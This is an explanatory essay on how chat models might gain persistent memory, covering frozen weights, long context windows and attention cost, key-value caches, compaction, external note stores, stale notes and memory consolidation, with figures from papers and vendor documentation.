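# Could memory turn a chat model into a persistent agent, and what would that change for capability and risk?

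## What does a chat model keep when a conversation ends?

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a large language model (a neural network that predicts text) that a company has adapted for conversation. Its weights, a very large collection of numbers that the company sets during training, determine how it responds to input. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, and when a conversation ends, the software normally clears the text the model was working from. The next conversation therefore starts with the same weights and none of the earlier text.

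Opinions differ on how serious this limitation is. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the inability to learn over time a "huge huge problem" and doubted that anyone would solve it within a few years. Two months later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Both are quoted in *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer.

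Engineers have three main ways to give a chat model continuity. They can increase the amount of text it takes into account at once, keep notes outside the model and feed them back in, or train the model on the conversation. Any of these might help turn a chat model into a persistent agent, a system that acts through tools and carries knowledge, lessons and aims from one conversation to the next. Some people expect such an agent to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Others worry more that safety tests lose their value if the system keeps changing after testing. Both claims depend on what happens mechanically when somebody types a message.

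### One message, step by step

Suppose a programmer opens a coding assistant on Monday and types: "This project uses PostgreSQL. Write a query that lists the overdue invoices." (PostgreSQL is a database program. Its queries differ in small ways from those of its rival MySQL.)

The model receives the programmer's message at the end of a longer prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Before the message, the software around the model places general instructions, descriptions of the tools the model can call, rules about file permissions, any standing instructions from the user and the name of the current folder. The software then converts the prompt into tokens, the units of text a language model reads and writes, which are often words or parts of words. The model receives each token as an integer that identifies an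 entry in a fixed vocabulary.

The model uses this row of integers to compute how probable each entry in the vocabulary is as the next token. The software picks one, adds it to the row and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time. Sometimes the output is a request to use a tool, for instance to open the file that lists the project's tables. The software then opens the file, appends its contents to the prompt and runs the model on the longer text. Bolin notes that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one.

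Now the programmer asks for a second query, for paid invoices. The model keeps no record of the first exchange, so the software sends all of it again. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, gives an example in which a request containing only a greeting has 12 input tokens. The next request contains the greeting, the model's reply "Hello!" and a new question, and has 30. According to the guide, developers may also write the model's earlier replies themselves. The model can continue from invented replies because it has no record of the real exchange to compare them with.

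With some services, the developer doesn't have to resend the conversation. OpenAI, for example, can store it on its servers and fetch it for each new turn, but still bills all the earlier tokens as input every time. Providers also reuse the computation from an unchanged prefix, which makes long conversations cheaper but doesn't change the model.

All this text has to fit in the context window, which is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* estimates that a window of 128,000 tokens can hold a 300-page book. Several current models have windows many times that size, though long contexts have drawbacks. A session is one continuous conversation or task, after which the software normally clears the context.

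### The weights before and after

A chat model's weights change during training but not during use. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with the desired output, works out in which direction each weight should move to reduce the error, and moves it slightly. During use, the model takes in tokens and outputs probabilities, and no step writes to the weights, which engineers call frozen. If someone copied the assistant's weights on Monday morning and again on Monday evening, the two copies would be identical, however many corrections the programmer had typed in between.

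Still, once the assistant has the sentence about PostgreSQL, it writes PostgreSQL queries for the rest of the session. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour caused by text in the context, with no change to the weights. It is possible because a fixed function can give different outputs for different inputs. In 2020, OpenAI showed with GPT-3 that a few examples in the prompt could adapt one model to many tasks. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that build up a library of skills, notes that if the weights are fixed, all adaptation must come from the input.

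Developers freeze the weights partly because updating them continually is costly and complicated. Freezing also lets one copy of the weights serve many users at once, which wouldn't work if every user needed a separate version. And a model that updated on each user's feedback would be easy to corrupt, because, as Transformer observes, malicious users could teach it to be racist. Freezing also helps safety testers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, so that evaluators test the same model that the public will use.

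Companies may train new versions of a model on feedback they have collected, so Monday's conversation could in principle affect a model released months later. But that training happens in a separate run, which the company controls, and it doesn't change the model the programmer is talking to.

Developers choose to freeze a model's weights after training, but a finished model can improve its own weights without another training run. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers on practice problems and a way to test changes. They blocked ordinary training. The model wrote new values into its own weights, and its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Smaller models of the same family either made no edit or made edits that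 broke them. This was a purpose-built laboratory session in which each attempt started again from the original weights, unlike a product that learns from its users.

### Tuesday morning

On Tuesday, the programmer starts a new session and asks for another query. Information from Monday could have lasted in the context, in a store outside the model, or in the weights.

A new session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, "begins with a fresh context window", according to Anthropic's documentation, so the model does not receive the sentence about PostgreSQL. If the programmer reopens Monday's conversation instead, the software sends Monday's text again and the assistant continues from there.

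A store outside the model may well hold the fact that the project uses PostgreSQL. In Claude Code, the programmer can write it into a file of instructions, or the assistant can write a similar note for itself after a correction, and the software loads these into the context when the next session starts. Several products now keep notes of this kind. The project's own files are also a store, since an assistant that opens the configuration file will find the name of the database there, even if nobody mentioned it on Monday. Both kinds of external memory work only when their contents are loaded back into the context as tokens, and Anthropic warns that Claude treats the notes as context, not as enforced settings. A person can open a note to correct or delete it, and would need to if the team moved to MySQL on Wednesday.

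The weights hold a lot of general information about PostgreSQL, such as its syntax and common errors, because the training text covered it extensively, but they hold nothing about this project. If a developer had trained Monday's fact into them overnight, the assistant could name the database on Tuesday without a note, but nobody could inspect or delete the fact as a line of text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing a harmful document from a store to fixing a reference, and removing a harmful pattern from weights, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably, to brain surgery.

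A compact notation covers these cases. The CLE Team (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, write θ for the weights, s for whatever the system retains outside them, e for the experience available to learn from, and U for the procedure that does the updating:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here n counts the updates, and on Monday e contains the programmer's sentence. With frozen weights, the result is (θₙ, sₙ₊₁), because the store gains a line and θ does not change. If no one writes a note, s does not change either, and the system keeps nothing from Monday's conversation.

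### Continual learning, and how long is persistent

Lasting change of this kind is called continual learning. Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, count a system as a continual learner if it "undergoes persistent updates during deployment", meaning while people are using it. The updates may be to the model's weights, its context, a bank of notes, its tools or the software around it. How *effective* a learner the system is depends on whether it updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and abilities efficiently from the updates, and keeps the abilities it already had.

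The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative defines continual learning more narrowly, as a change in the model's weights, so a product that looks up its old notes does not qualify. Under the wider definition, the programmer's file of instructions is already an early and weak form. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI systems and still disagree about whether those systems "have" continual learning. The wider definition is easier to work with because it leaves open which of the places matters most.

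Persistence is a matter of degree. Anthropic is testing a service that stores a conversation on its servers until five minutes after the last request. OpenAI saves individual responses for 30 days by default, but its conversation records have no such limit. A note in a file lasts until someone deletes it. Even within a session, a fact can be lost when software such as Codex replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a shorter summary, a step known as compaction. Lessons trained into a model's weights can also be lost, because companies withdraw old models. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, any lesson trained only into that model went with it, whereas a text note can pass to the successor unchanged.

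How long an assistant needs to keep what it learns depends on the job. If a context lasts through a three-month project, the assistant keeps what it learns for as long as it is useful to the project, even if the software then erases everything. Subramani and colleagues therefore count learning within a very long context as continual learning, though a weaker form than a weight update that lasts indefinitely.

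### The comparison with the brain

Researchers often explain the division between context and weights by analogy with human memory. The hippocampus records particular episodes quickly and keeps them fairly separate. The cortex changes slowly and builds up general knowledge from many episodes. The brain replays recent experiences, often during sleep, and the cortex gradually absorbs what they have in common. This account goes back to work by McClelland and others in 1995. *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a model for AI systems. Context and notes would do the fast learning, and occasional training would move the valuable part into the weights.

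This design is attractive, but today's chat products lack its most important part, the replay. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* states that no pathway leads from context to weights. It compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new ones, and get by with diaries and notebooks. In Google Research's *The sleep framework* (October 2026), Behrouz and Mirrokni proposed a sleep phase that would let a model take in new facts after release, but they too describe deployed models as largely static.

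Chat models differ from brains in other ways too. A brain keeps learning while it is in use; as Fan and colleagues remark, the brain that does the work is the one that changes. Recalling an episode partly restores the brain activity that went with it, whereas a model processes a stored note as it would a sentence written by anyone else. And unlike a brain, a chat model holds thousands of conversations at once, so training its shared weights on one programmer's work would also change the model for every other user.

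Brains also lose less of what they already know when they learn something new. A neural network spreads everything it has learned across the same weights, so changing them to store something new can damage something old. Researchers found in 1989 that training a network on one thing after another could overwrite earlier abilities or knowledge, which is called catastrophic forgetting. If a developer trained the assistant hard on Monday's session, it might know the database on Tuesday but be worse at some unrelated task that nobody thought to check. Much of the research on putting experience into weights aims to prevent this.

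### Recall, improvement and aims

Suppose the assistant does have a note, and on Tuesday it correctly says that the project uses PostgreSQL. This is recall, and many memory tests measure only that. LoCoMo, a well-known benchmark, uses questions about past conversations. The CLE Team points out that such tests don't show whether the retained knowledge makes the system better at later work.

Suppose the assistant also wrote a query in MySQL's style on Monday, the query failed, and the programmer corrected it. If the assistant improves from experience, its queries on Tuesday should be right more often, even on tables it has not seen before. Testing this requires a series of related tasks, and preferably a comparison with the same assistant working without its notes. Files and applications that carry over from one day to the next do not show improvement, since they can keep the work continuous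 without making the assistant any more capable.

If Monday ended with half the invoices moved to new tables, an assistant that keeps its aim would move the rest on Tuesday without a reminder, unless the programmer had cancelled the task. A file can record the aim, but acting on it at the right time requires more than storage. An assistant could answer every question about Monday and still repeat Monday's mistakes, and one that had stopped making them might still do nothing until someone prompted it.

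## How far can a longer context window go?

The simplest way to carry Monday's conversation into Tuesday is to never clear it. With a large enough window, the programmer could keep one session open for the whole project, and the model would receive every earlier message each time it replied. This is difficult because attention, the step in which a language model relates the tokens in its context to one another, takes more computation and memory as the context grows.

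### How attention works

Nearly all chat models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer processes its input in layers. At the start of each layer, every token has a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token and whatever the model has computed about it so far. The layer multiplies this vector by three matrices of weights to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The model compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens to determine which are relevant, then collects information from their values.

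Suppose the assistant is halfway through the query for overdue invoices and needs a date function, which PostgreSQL and MySQL write differently. The model takes the query of the latest token and computes its dot product with the key of each earlier token, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A high score marks a good match, and here the token for "PostgreSQL" might get one. The model divides every score by √d, where d is the length of a key, to keep the scores in a range that suits training. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive proportions that sum to one. Finally, the model adds up the values of all the tokens in those proportions. If the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, the calculation is:

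Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units that engineers call heads, and each head has its own query matrix.

In a chat model, a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token needs one comparison, the second needs two, and the last of n tokens needs n. The total is n(n + 1)/2, or roughly half of n², so ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. In every head of every layer, a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons, and a prompt of a million tokens takes about 500 billion.

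### The key-value cache

The software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to repeat most of this work for every token it writes. These keys and values never change, because earlier tokens do not attend to later ones. For each new token, the model computes one new query, key and value, and compares the query with the stored keys. That takes n comparisons instead of another n²/2.

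This saves computation but takes up memory. Consider a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of width 128, which stores each number in 2 bytes. These are the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. Each token needs a key and a value in every head of every layer:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB

A million tokens therefore take about 330 GB. The model's 70 billion weights take 140 GB at the same precision, and all users share them, but each long session needs its own cache. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB of memory. The chips also have to read the whole cache for every token the model writes, so a long context slows the reply even when the arithmetic is fast. This design already shrinks the cache by having 64 query heads share 8 key-value heads. If each query head had its own keys and values, the cache would take 2.6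 TB.

Providers can keep a cache between requests, and their prices show how much computation this saves. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 if the cache already holds them. Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) gives $8 and $0.40 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* notes that OpenAI doubles both input prices for any request above 272,000 tokens. At those rates, a prompt of 900,000 tokens costs $14.40 the first time and $0.72 on each later turn that finds it in the cache. OpenAI keeps the cache for 30 minutes, or for 12 hours at a higher price, so a programmer who returns after a weekend pays the full price again.

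### How much text the models accept

Early chat models accepted about 8,000 tokens, and later ones 32,000 or 128,000. According to Google's *Long context*, Gemini was the first to accept a million tokens, enough for eight average-length novels or 50,000 lines of code.

The leading models of late 2026 have stayed close to that figure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has the same limits. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) both list one million, and the website AI Toolbox gives the same figure for Google's current models. Google advertised two million tokens as "coming soon" for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but FutureSearch's *What maximum INPUT context window will Gemini 3.5 Pro officially advertise* (2026) records that the model stayed at one million.

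A chat product may also offer a smaller context window than the model supports. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a limit of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, 500,000 for Claude Fable 5, and 200,000 for models it doesn't list.

A million tokens is a lot for a conversation but not for a working agent. An agent that produces 50 tokens a second fills the window in 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. It would produce 1.44 million tokens in an eight-hour day and 360 million in a year of 250 such days. The cache for that year would take up about 118 TB on the example model above.

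Agents that read files fill the window even faster. In *Context engineering*, a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, He (2026) had an agent read eight long reviews of animals and yeast used in research on ageing. By the agent's fifth call to the model, the context had reached 335,279 tokens, 96% of which were text from the files.

### How much text the models use well

A model can accept a document without making good use of it. Google says its models find a single fact in a long context with about 99% accuracy, but are less accurate, sometimes much less, when a question depends on several facts. Google says a developer who needs 100 facts at 99% accuracy would probably have to send 100 separate requests.

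Finding a single fact is also easier when the question repeats its wording. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) tested models without that help. The researchers hid one sentence in long passages from books, such as one saying that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and asked which character had been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, because searching for "Dresden" finds nothing. The researchers tested about a dozen models with advertised windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, all but two scored less than half as high as they had on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

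Newer models do better, though the gap has not closed everywhere. In one demanding test, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce its reply to a particular one. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, reports a score of 77.0% on conversations of up to 128,000 tokens and 26.3% at a million. A few months later, Anthropic reported 76% at a million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, against 18.5% for its older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training can evidently extend the usable length a good deal without changing the advertised length. But reproducing an old reply is easier than, say, noticing that a decision from March conflicts with a requirement from June.

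Long contexts may be hard partly because the attention proportions sum to one, so each additional token takes some attention away from the others. Suppose one token is relevant and all the others get the same lower score. For the relevant token to receive half of the total attention, its score has to exceed the others by about the natural logarithm of the number of tokens, which is 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million. The model therefore has to separate relevant from irrelevant text more sharply as the context grows, but its training data contains far fewer long documents than short ones to learn this from.

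### Ways to stretch the window

Some designs reduce computation by limiting most layers to nearby text. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* describes a family of open models with windows of up to 256,000 tokens. In most of their layers, a token attends only to the last 512 or 1,024 tokens. Full-attention layers are placed between these, and *Primers • Gemma 4* notes that the final layer always has full attention. At 256,000 tokens, a full-attention layer makes about 125 times as many comparisons as one limited to the last 1,024. Information from further back can still reach the end of the text, but only through the full-attention layers, where computation still grows with n².

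Sparse attention selects tokens by relevance instead of distance. In DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model from 2025, a small scoring network selects 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one, and full attention runs only on those. The scoring network still has to score every earlier token, so the number of comparisons grows with n², but each comparison takes much less computation. If the network leaves out a token that matters, the main model can't attend to it in that layer.

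Linear attention gets rid of the growing cache altogether. It leaves out the softmax and adds each new key and value to a running total S, a matrix of fixed size:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ) vₜᵀ

Here kₜ and vₜ are the key and value of token t, and φ is a simple function that the designer chooses. To read from the matrix S, the model multiplies it by φ of the current query. If keys and values have width 128 and φ keeps that width, S holds 16,384 numbers per head, however long the text is. An ordinary cache holds 256 million numbers per head after a million tokens. But different facts share the same space in S and interfere with one another, which makes exact recall less reliable, so developers often combine linear-attention layers with some full-attention layers. Researchers have also built models that revise such a state more selectively and treat it as a memory.

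A developer who knows in advance which document people will ask about can prepare a smaller cache for it, which Eyuboglu and colleagues (2025) call a Cartridge. They have the model generate many practice conversations about the document. They then train a small set of keys and values, with the model's weights frozen, until the model's predictions match those it would make with the whole document in its context. In their tests, Cartridges performed as well as the full text while using 38.6 times less memory. At that ratio, the 330 GB in the example would shrink to less than 9 GB.

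The method also let a model with a 128,000-token window use a 484,000-token textbook on the grammar of Kalamang, a language from western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. However, a new Cartridge has to be trained whenever the document changes, so the method suits a grammar better than a project that changes every hour. A Cartridge is also a block of numbers, so people can't read it as they can the document.

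The model can also leave most of the text outside its window and search it for what it needs. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab stored a long input in a programming environment and gave the model only the question and the means to write code. The model could search the text for a word, cut it into pieces, and call a copy of itself to read each piece and report back. This worked on inputs up to about a hundred times longer than the model's window. Commercial agents divide up work in a similar way. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, each with its own context. The main model then depends on their reports, and it can miss a connection between two pieces if the subagents, each reading only one piece, leave out the details that link them.

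### Compaction

When a session still outgrows the window, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the conversation with a summary. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*, describes a version in which a second program monitors the token count. When the count passes a threshold, such as 150,000, the program pauses the agent, copies its context, has a language model summarise the copy, replaces the original with the summary and lets the agent continue.

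He tested what such a summary keeps by rerunning the agent with the eight reviews, this time with compaction set to start at 180,000 tokens. When compaction started, the agent had read all eight files, more than 300,000 tokens of text, and the summary was 2,783 tokens long. He searched it for six details and found all three that were central to the task, such as the typical lifespan of a laboratory worm, but none of the three that came from tables in the appendices. This was one run with a crude check, which only looked for strings such as "18" anywhere in the summary, but one would expect this pattern from a text less than a hundredth as long as the original.

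If the lost text came from a file, the agent can open the file again. For that reason, where a gentler step is enough, He recommends deleting old tool results from the context but keeping a record that the agent called the tool. But once the software removes something the programmer said from the context, the agent has nowhere to look it up.

A long project needs many compactions, and each one works from the previous summary, so a detail lost in one can't be recovered in the next. If a detail has an 80% chance of surviving each compaction, it has a 33% chance of surviving five and an 11% chance of surviving ten. Waites argues that after several compactions an agent can quickly lose track of what the user said at the beginning, and experiments on repeated compaction have measured such losses.

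Summaries are especially likely to leave out the reasons behind decisions. Suppose the programmer rejects an index on the invoice table because it would slow down the nightly import. The first summary may record both the decision and the reason. The next one has to be short and useful for the next step, so it may keep only "no index on invoices". A month later the team replaces the nightly import, and the index would now be a good idea, but the agent keeps avoiding it because its context no longer links the rule to the import. The agent might equally drop the rule as arbitrary and add the index while it would still slow down the import.

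Lost context can also affect safety. Waites imagines a user who mentions a gambling problem, chats about sport for four hours, and then asks for betting tips. By then the summaries are full of sport and have dropped the gambling problem, so the model no longer has the information that should have stopped it from giving tips.

Waites's remedy is to pin important text, so that each compaction copies it word for word. Pinned text at the start of the context also stays in the key-value cache, so keeping it takes little compute. But someone has to recognise in time that the text is important, and in the case of the index, nobody knew on Monday that the reason would matter a month later.

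The agent may not know that anything is missing. Waites asked an agent whose context had just been compacted whether it had undergone a compaction. It said no, and explained the summary in its context as a briefing the system provides at the start of a conversation. When Waites added a line giving the number of compactions so far, the agent answered correctly.

### What a very long window would change

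If the engineering problems were solved, a model could accept a billion tokens with modest computing resources and use all of them well. The programmer's assistant would then have an unbroken record of the project, with every correction and every reason in its original wording. Compaction would be unnecessary, and for many jobs the record would provide all the continuity anyone needs.

It could also learn a good deal from that record. Google reports that Gemini, given a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences in its context, learned to translate from English into Kalamang roughly as well as a person who studied the same materials. With hundreds or thousands of worked examples in the prompt, a model can perform a specific task about as well as one trained for it.

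But Gemini has this skill only while the grammar is in its context. Its weights have not changed, so in a new session without the grammar, it translates no better than it did before reading it. Even with the grammar in context, the model has to attend to the text again for every sentence it translates. A person who has learned Kalamang no longer needs the book, and can build on that knowledge when learning a related language.

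A long history also belongs to one instance, or running copy, of the model. If a thousand programmers each have an assistant, a correction one programmer makes doesn't reach the other 999 assistants. A provider could start new sessions from a copy of one assistant's history, but combining all thousand histories would mean putting them end to end, which would take a billion tokens if each filled a million-token window. Most of that text would be irrelevant to any given user, and much of it would be confidential.

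Developers already run tasks longer than any window they offer. Claude Fable 5's chat window holds 500,000 tokens, but Anthropic says the model "stays focused across millions of tokens" and improves its work by using notes it has written for itself.

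## How do stored notes carry information between sessions?

A note is much shorter than the session it comes from. A session on Monday may fill hundreds of thousands of tokens, while the note "This project uses PostgreSQL" takes fewer than ten, and the model needs little else on Tuesday to write queries in the right SQL dialect. But a person or program has to guess on Monday what information the model will need later. A person or program also has to find the note when it is needed and notice when it stops being true.

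### The life of a note

The first step is to choose what to record. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, relied on strong cues such as an explicit request to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares this to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. Developers can also prompt the model to take notes without a user's request. Anthropic's *Memory tool* adds to the model's instructions a warning that its context "might be reset at any moment", which would lose any progress it had not recorded.

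Next, the model writes the note by outputting a tool request with a file name and some text, and the software saves the file. The text has to make sense to a reader who has not seen the conversation. In a store that covers three projects, "Invoicing project: database is PostgreSQL 16, according to the programmer, Monday" is more useful than "Uses PostgreSQL", because in a later session the model can tell what the note is about, where the fact came from and how old it is.

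The software then files the note, perhaps under a key such as *invoicing/database*, so that a later statement about the same subject is stored with it.

On Tuesday, the software has to retrieve it. A small set of notes can go into the context whole, and with a larger set the model can open files by name or the software can search. Many systems search by meaning. A separate network, called an embedding model, turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. If **q** is the vector of Tuesday's request and **n** that of a note, the software ranks the notes by

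similarity = (**q** · **n**) / (|**q**| |**n**|)

and copies the best matches into the prompt until they reach a token limit. The last step, revising or deleting the note when the facts change, is where memory systems differ most.

### Files, searchable stores and profiles

The idea of letting a model manage its own notes dates back to at least 2023, when Packer and colleagues described MemGPT. In that system, a language model moved information between its context and outside storage, much as an operating system moves data between fast memory and disk.

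Anthropic's memory tool, launched in 2025, is a simple system for storing notes. The model gets commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete files in one folder, along with an instruction to check that folder before doing anything else. The developer's own software carries out the commands and keeps the files. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends that the first session write a progress log and a checklist of features, and that each later session start by reading both and end by updating the log. If half the invoices have been moved to new tables by Monday night, Tuesday's session can find out from the log which half. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports an internal test on search tasks in which clearing old tool results from the context improved performance by 29%, and adding the memory tool brought the gain to 39%.

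Anthropic also hosts notes. Its *Using agent memory* describes a memory store, which appears to the agent as an ordinary folder. A store holds up to 2,000 notes of at most about 25,000 tokens each, or about 50 million tokens in all, fifty times the largest context window Anthropic offers. An agent with a full store therefore has to choose which notes to open, and Anthropic recommends many small, focused files. A session can use up to eight stores, for example a read-only one for company conventions and another for the project. Making a store read-only also stops hostile text from getting into it.

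A searchable store doesn't depend on good file names, and it can grow very large. But a search can miss the relevant note when it has little in common with the request. If a user who once said she was vegetarian asks for meal ideas, nothing in her request points to that note. A profile avoids this because the software puts a short description of the user into every new chat. ChatGPT has elements of both. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends saved memories for anything the user always wants ChatGPT to keep in mind, since its references to past chats don't cover every detail. But a profile has to stay short, and most of it is irrelevant to most requests. Details about the invoicing database belong in a project file, because they would be a distraction when the programmer asks for a recipe.

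### The project changes databases

On Wednesday the team moves to MySQL. If nobody changes the note, Thursday's session starts with a false statement in its context. MySQL rejects some of the resulting queries, which makes those mistakes obvious, but it runs others and returns wrong results. For example, two vertical bars join pieces of text in PostgreSQL, but MySQL by default reads them as "or", so a query that should list customers' full names returns a column of zeros. An assistant with no note might have opened the configuration file and written the query correctly.

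Suppose the programmer does mention the move, and the assistant writes a second note. The store now holds both, and the question "Which database does the project use?" matches them about equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time. Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but the old one stayed in the context, and one of the two models tested gave worse answers than it had with unsorted results. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents that received an old and a new value together averaged them, asked the user, or picked the old one.

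For facts that people revise, *When Does Memory Help?* provisionally recommends overwriting the old note. But the software must first recognise that the old and new notes concern the same fact. In Murshed's test, a method that matched exact names got 97.2% of the facts right when every statement used the full name. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, it got 16.9% right. The same problem can arise when a programmer types "we're on MySQL now", which names neither the project nor the old database.

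Other notes may depend on the one that changed. If the assistant noted on Monday that backups should use pg_dump, PostgreSQL's backup program, that advice stays in the store after someone corrects the database entry. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) studies such notes.

Overwriting can also destroy information that was still useful. *AMBER* (2026) compared web agents that rewrote their memory at each step with agents that only added to it. When agents rewrote their memory, the website's feedback was still there after two steps in 25.6% of runs, and after five steps in 0.8%. These agents averaged 1.95 repeats of an action the site had already rejected, compared with 1.29 for the agents that only added to their memory.

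A system can avoid both problems by keeping the old value but marking when it stopped being true. Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) built such a system for coding agents in *LEDGER*. A language model extracts facts from each session, and fixed rules determine which value is current. In their example, the user says on day 1 that a service runs on PostgreSQL 14. On day 3 an old README file gives version 12, which the system records but does not use, because its rules rank users above documents. On day 9 a migration log shows version 16. The system closes the entry for version 14 and opens a new one, so it can answer both "What do we use now?" and "What did we use on day 6?"

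The full system, which also searches old messages when it has no matching fact, answered 91.1% of questions correctly on test sequences not used during development. The same model scored 83.3% when it received the entire history. In a 540-day simulation, the model's accuracy with the entire history fell from 89.4% to 70.5%. The history never exceeded about 4,400 tokens, so its length is unlikely to explain the decline. Over the same period, the share of questions for which the history contained an outdated or otherwise wrong value rose from 29% to 55%.

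The comparison favours LEDGER somewhat, because its designers wrote the test and built the same ranking of sources into the test. The test used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, to answer, and a stronger model might interpret a short history correctly without help. The ranking can also cause errors, since a correct new document can't override an old statement from the user.

### When old notes are worse than none

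*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang et al., 2026) tests whether outdated notes can leave an agent worse off than no memory at all. The agent works through 160 tasks in four phases of 40. It picks a tool for each task and learns whether the choice worked, and its memory records which tool worked for which kind of task. In the third phase the right tool changes, but nothing in the task description reveals this. The researchers ran the sequence with 50 random seeds.

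An agent with an append-only memory, which keeps every record in use, succeeded on 21.0% of the third-phase tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. The old records repeatedly led the agent to use a tool that no longer worked.

Overwriting also scored 21.0%. It replaced a record only when the agent had a new success under the same key, and the agent had none because it kept choosing the old tool.

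Counting failures as evidence against a record fixed the problem. For each record, the researchers' system, TEPA, keeps the number of observations that support it, s, and the number that contradict it, f, and estimates how reliable it is:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

If q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, the system withdraws the record. This rule alone would be slow, since a record with 20 successes would need 49 failures, more than the whole phase contains. A second rule uses only recent results. Once there are at least three, the system withdraws the record if fewer than 34% of them were successes, so two failures out of three are enough. TEPA succeeded on 95.0% of third-phase tasks, and most of its failures came in the first few tasks after the change. Without the withdrawal step, it succeeded on 21.1%. Withdrawn records go into an archive, and the system can restore them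 if the old tool starts working again.

Simple programs, not a language model, chose the tools in these runs, so the figures show the effect of each memory rule. A capable model might abandon a failing tool regardless of its notes. A separate test used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with a stream of facts, some of which later statements corrected. Append-only memory scored 58.3%, while TEPA and plain overwriting both scored 89.0%. Overwriting is therefore enough when someone states the new fact, but otherwise the system has to learn from failures.

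TEPA did worse than append-only memory on questions that require chaining several facts together, scoring 4% against 8%. In a test of changed user preferences, the version of TEPA with extra checks did about as well overall as using no memory, because the current session already contained the right answer.

Waiting for failures is a poor strategy if the first failure is expensive. The risk is greater when an assistant acts on an old note instead of only answering from it, because it may send a payment to the wrong account. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) argues that after an unannounced change, only a check of the live system at the moment of use can show whether a note still holds. This is easy for the invoicing project, since the assistant can query the server to find out which database it runs. Checking every note before every action would be slow and take too many resources,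 so the agent has to choose which notes to check.

### Dreaming

Even with careful updates, duplicates and contradictions build up because the agent adds notes in each session without seeing the whole store. *Hippo* (2026) reports that agents whose memory grew without maintenance improved at first, then performed worse than agents with no memory. Companies have therefore begun to reorganise notes between sessions, a process Anthropic and OpenAI both call dreaming.

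Anthropic announced its version, called dreaming, in May 2026. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a dream takes a memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions. Over minutes or tens of minutes, a model merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries with the latest value and looks for patterns across sessions. If the programmer mentioned MySQL on Wednesday and nobody made a note, the model can find the remark in the transcript. It writes the results to a new store and leaves the original unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) explains that developers can also let dreaming update the memory without review. It also reports that in tests run by Harvey, a legal AI company, Harvey's agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming as without it.

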